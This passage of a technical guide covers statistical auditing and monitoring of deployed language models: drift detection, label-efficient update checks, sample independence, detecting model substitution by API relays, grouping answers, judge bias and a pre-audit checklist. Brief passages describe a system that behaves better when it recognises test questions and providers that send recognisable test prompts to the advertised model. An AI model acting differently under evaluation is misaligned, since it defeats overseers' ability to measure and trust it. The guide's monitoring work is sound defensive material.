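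The number of spot checks should depend on how much a delay in detecting errors costs. In the example, the fall to 98% accuracy causes 144 extra errors a day, which cost \$28,800. Doubling the checks to 100 a day adds about \$91,000 a year, but it shortens detection by more than five days and so saves about \$157,000 each time accuracy falls this far. The extra checks would pay for themselves if one such fall happened every year.

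If labels arrive a week late, detection takes a week longer. Late labels can also bias the test. Wrong answers may be labeled sooner than correct ones, because someone complains about them, so the first labels to arrive may overstate the error rate. The overseer should process labels in the order in which the answers were drawn, even if this means waiting for some labels.

When a language model labels the monitored model's answers, an apparent change in those answers may be a change in the judge instead. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two cases by mixing anchor items, answers whose labels are already known, with the new answers sent to the judge. If the judge's verdicts on the anchor items change, the judge has drifted. An e-process on the anchor items raised a false alarm in 3% of streams with no change, while a conventional test on a moving window did so in 75% of them on one dataset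 and 67% on the other. The e-process detected most real changes in the judge at least 97% of the time, but it detected one subtle change only 83% of the time.

After an alarm, the overseer has to recalibrate and restart the test. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that the false-alarm guarantee covers only the period up to the restart. To limit false alarms over the monitor's lifetime, the overseer has to divide the error budget among the restarts.

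### Checking a model update by labelling only what changed

An update gives the overseer a reason to check the model before any drift test could raise an alarm. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to do this that takes less work than a new audit. The overseer runs the old and new models on the same questions. When the two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the questions they answer differently can change the accuracy.

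Suppose the old and new models' answers differ on 300 of 10,000 questions. People label these 300 and find 70 where only the old model was right, 50 where only the new one was right and 180 where both were wrong. The new model got 20 fewer questions right, so accuracy has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, and nobody had to label the other 9,700 questions to find this out.

Balachandran's method, DISCERN, first uses an anytime-valid interval to estimate how often the models' answers differ. If the company accepts a loss of up to 1 point and the models differ on less than 1% of questions, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the differing answers, and the method weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the models differ on a share $\rho$ of questions and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$, the number of labels grows as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$.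 Labelling questions without first comparing the answers takes on the order of $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ten times as many when $\rho$ is 10%.

In tests with a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. When the models differed on more than 1% of questions, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. DISCERN raised an alarm for 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by 2 points or more and none for updates that did no harm. Most of these updates were small changes to simple classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

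A chatbot's random sampling makes the method less efficient. If two replies from an unchanged model differ on 10% of questions, an update that changes nothing will seem to change 10% of the answers and will never pass the label-free test. The overseer can reduce this sampling noise by comparing the most frequent of several replies to each question. The method also requires access to the old model. Once a provider redirects requests to a newer version, the overseer can compare the new answers only with those already stored.

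A model can pass every audit and still get gradually worse. Balachandran keeps the chance of any false verdict in a long series of updates below a fixed limit by giving each audit a smaller share of the error budget. But if the tolerance is 1 point, ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points all pass correctly, and together they lower it by 9 points. An overseer can catch this by also comparing each new version with the first one approved.

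DISCERN's main guarantee excludes calibration error, because a model's confidence can change when its answer doesn't. Suppose the old model had 96% confidence in a group of answers and 96% of them were right, so the monitor escalated them. The new model gives the same answers with 98% confidence. Accuracy is unchanged and the update passes without labels, but the monitor now accepts these answers, at an average cost of \$8 each instead of \$5 for a review.

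Balachandran offers a partial extension for measures that change smoothly with confidence. The squared error of a confidence score can change by at most twice the change in the score. If the new model's confidences differ from the old ones by 0.4 percentage points on average, the average squared error differs by at most 0.008, and the overseer can calculate this bound without labels. The bound limits how much worse the scores can have become, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated.

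To recalibrate, the overseer can run the new model on the questions labelled for the last audit. If an answer is the same, the overseer can reuse its old label to check the new model's confidence, so only changed answers need new labels. This works if those questions still resemble the ones users ask and the new model hasn't been trained on them.

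## Checking that the samples meet the test's assumptions

A stopping rule or an audit keeps its stated error rate only if the data meet its assumptions. Before paying for any labels, an overseer can use unlabelled replies to check whether repeats are independent and whether the model has stayed the same.

### Independent repeats

Repeated samples give less information than the same number of independent samples if one reply influences another or if something influences several replies at once. An interface may store a reply and return it again for the same prompt. If the overseer repeats a question within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answer. With a fixed random seed, the software may make the same random choices every time. Mouzouni also lists changes to the model while the overseer collects data, random errors in an automated grouping step, and servers that process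 requests in batches.

If every pair of replies to a question has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $K$ replies is only as precise as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. With $\rho$ at 0.1, ten replies are worth 10/1.9, or about 5.3, and it takes 21 replies to match seven independent ones. No number of replies is worth more than $1/\rho$, which is ten here. Replies to an easy question usually agree even when they are independent, so $\rho$ counts only agreement beyond what the answer distribution explains.

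The formula doesn't restore a test's error rate. Suppose a model's true probability of answering 42 is one half, but a cache returns a copy of the first reply 30% of the time. If the first reply is 42, each later one is 42 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. An overseer who bets on 42 with the uniform mixture will then eventually certify it, even though its true probability isn't above one half. An e-process doesn't need fully independent replies, but it does need the chance of 42 to stay at or below one half whatever the earlier replies were. Wald's test, CITE and Bayesian thresholds can fail in the same way.

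Mouzouni's conformal guarantee still holds when replies are dependent, although the dependence may lead to a poor ranking of the answers and so make the lists longer. Dependence between replies also doesn't invalidate audits that count each prompt once.

Copies are easy to spot in long replies. If a model chooses between two equally likely words at 20 points, two independent replies match word for word about one time in a million. To find weaker dependence, the overseer can send requests in batches at different times. If two replies from the same batch give the same answer 64% of the time, and two from different batches do so 60% of the time, the correlation within a batch is (0.64 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.1.

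An overseer can help keep the samples independent by starting a new conversation for each reply, leaving the seed unset, turning off any caching of replies and spreading the requests over time. Adding random text to the prompt also prevents cached replies, but it may change the distribution of answers.

### A model that stays the same

A provider can replace a model, change its settings or run it at lower numerical precision during an audit. The counts then mix two answer distributions. If the answer 42 has a probability of 0.8 in the first 20 replies and 0.3 in the next 20, the overseer will see it about 22 times in 40 and estimate its probability as 0.55, which is wrong for both halves of the sample.

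Such changes are common on some platforms. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 interfaces for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the hosting company confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

The test compares an interface's current outputs with its earlier ones. It uses border inputs, prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near 0, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The overseer samples five such prompts 50 times each at the start and three times each at every check. When a tie is unbroken, three samples still all match 25% of the time, so one prompt isn't enough, but this happens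 on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The test can't be used as designed on recent models whose temperature users can't lower.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking the model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often. The overseer asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with those from 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted source. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five p-values. For the four models in their cost analysis, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

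Miao and colleagues designed the test for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. An overseer who buys directly from the provider could use it by storing replies before the audit and comparing them with later ones. A changed setting, such as temperature, can also trigger the test, so a positive result doesn't prove that the model is different. Detecting these changes is still useful to an overseer who measures agreement, because temperature affects agreement too.

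A relay may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or coin flips and look for tells, replies that the advertised model would rarely give. If a share $\epsilon$ of requests goes to the substitute and a share $q$ of its replies are tells, the overseer will see at least one tell with probability $1-\delta$ after

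$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\,q}$$

queries. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, $q$ at 50% and $\delta$ at 5%, that is 60. If the two models' replies overlap too much for clear tells, the number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead. The method almost never detects a change of temperature alone. Zhang and colleagues exclude such changes on purpose, because they don't save the relay money, so the overseer needs another check for them.

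Honest companies that host the same open-weight model use different settings, and *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this. The overseer runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply would be if it came from that model. The method fits one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. It flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time.

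| Test | Compares the interface with | Queries per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | Its own earlier replies | 15 | AUROC of 0.9 for changes to nine small open-weight models |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted source of the same model | 250 | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models |
| Zhang and colleagues, all requests diverted | A trusted source and likely substitutes | 8 or 17 on average, depending on the substitute | Detected by an e-process at a 5% limit |
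| Zhang and colleagues, 30% diverted | A trusted source and likely substitutes | 28 or 68 on average | Detected in over 99% of runs |
| *API-TAIL*, 10% diverted | A local copy of the model | 200 | Detected at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers set the tests' thresholds to tolerate the same honest variation. *DiFR* (2025) describes both tests. Model Equality Testing compares samples of whole replies from two sources, and the Rank-based Uniformity Test compares one reply per prompt with about 100 from a local copy. In one setting, *API-TAIL* also never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model.

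A provider that recognizes test prompts can send them to the correct model and all other prompts to a different one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

An overseer should run one of these checks before, during and after the audit. If the model has changed, the audit has to start again. After deployment, drift alarms check for changes.

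### Grouping answers

Suppose a model says when a company filed a report. Ten replies give "3 May" three times, "May 3" twice, "5 March" three times and "3/5" twice. The margin depends on the grouping rule:

| Rule | Votes for the leading answer | Votes for the runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only identical wordings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Group "3 May" with "May 3", keep "3/5" separate | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
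| Also read "3/5" as 3 May | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Read "3/5" as 5 March instead | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Counting one answer as several usually means the overseer collects more replies than necessary, though it can also make the wrong answer look the most common. Counting different answers as one is more dangerous, because the overseer may certify an answer that the model rarely gives. Collecting more replies doesn't help, since the same mistake affects them too.

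Conformal lists remain valid when replies are badly grouped, but they get longer. When Mouzouni ranked GPT-4.1's replies about film recommendations without grouping them, the average list grew from 1.10 answers to 1.81.

The overseer can look for grouping errors by reading a random sample of pairs of replies that the rule merged and pairs that it kept apart. Repeating the analysis with a stricter rule and a looser one also helps. If the verdict changes, the overseer should treat the question as undecided until someone has read the replies.

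### Grading answers

Errors in grading can do even more damage. The judge that approved 38–94% of the wrong answers in Mouzouni's tests was GPT-4.1, working without a reference answer. The table compares its verdicts with the true labels:

| Model and benchmark | True accuracy | Judge's approval rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on GSM8K | 93.6% | 98.6% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 on HumanEval | 64.6% | 91.5% | 93% |
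| GPT-4.1 on MMLU | 78.8% | 96.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 on BigBench | 75.2% | 73.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU | 66.6% | 76.6% | 38% |

On BigBench, the judge's approval rate almost matched the share of correct answers, but only because its errors cancelled out. It approved 77% of the wrong answers and rejected about 28% of the right ones, so it agreed with the true label on only 60% of questions. An overseer who compared only the averages would have thought the judge was excellent. Asking it up to 20 times and taking the majority verdict changed the approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%, because repetition removes random errors but not consistent ones.

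On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels. It saw the question and the answer but no reference answer, and in one test it graded its own replies. The reliability level of 96.8% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4.1 accepts its own usual answer, which may differ from how often that answer is true. Mouzouni argues that the judge didn't favor its own model, since models from two other families had similar coverage. But a judge that accepted too many wrong answers from every model would have produced the same pattern.

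The human-labelled sample that measures a judge's bias has to include enough wrong answers. GPT-4.1's first answers on GSM8K included only 32 wrong ones, so the 94% estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 98%.

### Representative questions

Even perfect labels measure the model's accuracy only on the questions in the audit. Suppose a model's unanimous answers are right 98% of the time on easy questions and 70% of the time on hard ones. The overseer labels 500 unanimous answers, 450 to easy questions and 50 to hard ones, and finds that about 95% are right. In use, 60% of the unanimous answers are to hard questions, so only about 81% are right. The error rate is about four times as high as in the audit, even though the model and its score are the same.

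The overseer can repair this by reweighting. Each labelled answer gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{share of this type in use}}{\text{share of this type in the audit}},$$

which is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for hard questions and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for easy ones. The weighted accuracy is then about 81%, as it should be. But 50 answers now carry 60% of the weight, so the standard error rises from about 1 point to about 4. Mouzouni suggests the same kind of weighting for conformal thresholds.

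Reweighting requires the overseer to know which features of a question affect the model's accuracy and how common those features are in real use. An unlabelled log of real questions can show how common they are. But if the log contains tax questions and the audit had none, reweighting cannot make up for the missing labels. Reweighting also fails if the model's accuracy on the same type of question has changed.

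A correction can reduce a confidence score's average error but increase its error on some groups of questions. Dey and colleagues used 777 unlabelled prompts to adapt a confidence score for a Llama model to harder mathematics problems. The score's average squared error fell by 0.006 overall but rose by 0.005 on prealgebra. An overseer who cares about a particular group of questions therefore needs labels from that group.

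A system that behaves differently when tested also violates this assumption. If it is right 99% of the time on questions that look like a test and 80% of the time on others, 10,000 more test questions will only make the overseer surer of the 99%. To find the difference, the overseer needs test questions that the system can't tell from those in actual use, or labels for its answers in actual use.

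### Choices made after seeing the results

An overseer can meet every other assumption and still get a wrong result by choosing the analysis to fit the data. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and the overseer certifies it if five replies all give the answer being tested. The chance of false certification is 3.1% if the overseer names that answer beforehand, but 6.25% if they pick whichever answer the replies agree on. Checking several values of $K$ and reporting the one that passes is another form of the repeated-looks problem.

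Prompt wordings and thresholds offer even more room for choice. Suppose an overseer tries five wordings on 100 different questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 75% with every wording. The highest measured accuracy of the five will be about 80% on average. A company that requires more than 75% might then approve the model because of luck.

Real wordings can differ much more than this. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices of wording or model shifted text classification results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that because queries are cheap, researchers can easily keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. They compare this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Under their protocol, researchers set the number of prompts, samples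 and models in advance and report how much the results vary.

An overseer can explore on pilot data, then fix the choices and test them on fresh questions. Dey and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee of their betting test for corrected scores doesn't cover a procedure or budget chosen after comparing the results of several.

### Pre-audit checklist

1. Send a few dozen repeats in separate conversations, without a fixed seed or cached replies, and look for exact copies.
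2. Record the model version and settings, and store replies for a later check that the model hasn't changed.
3. Write down the grouping rule and try a stricter and a looser one on pilot replies.
4. If a model will grade the answers, have people label a sample with enough wrong answers to measure how many it approves.
5. Compare the audit's questions with a log of real ones, and add any type that is missing.
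6. Fix the prompt, $K$, the threshold and the way to choose the target answer, and set aside fresh questions for the final test.
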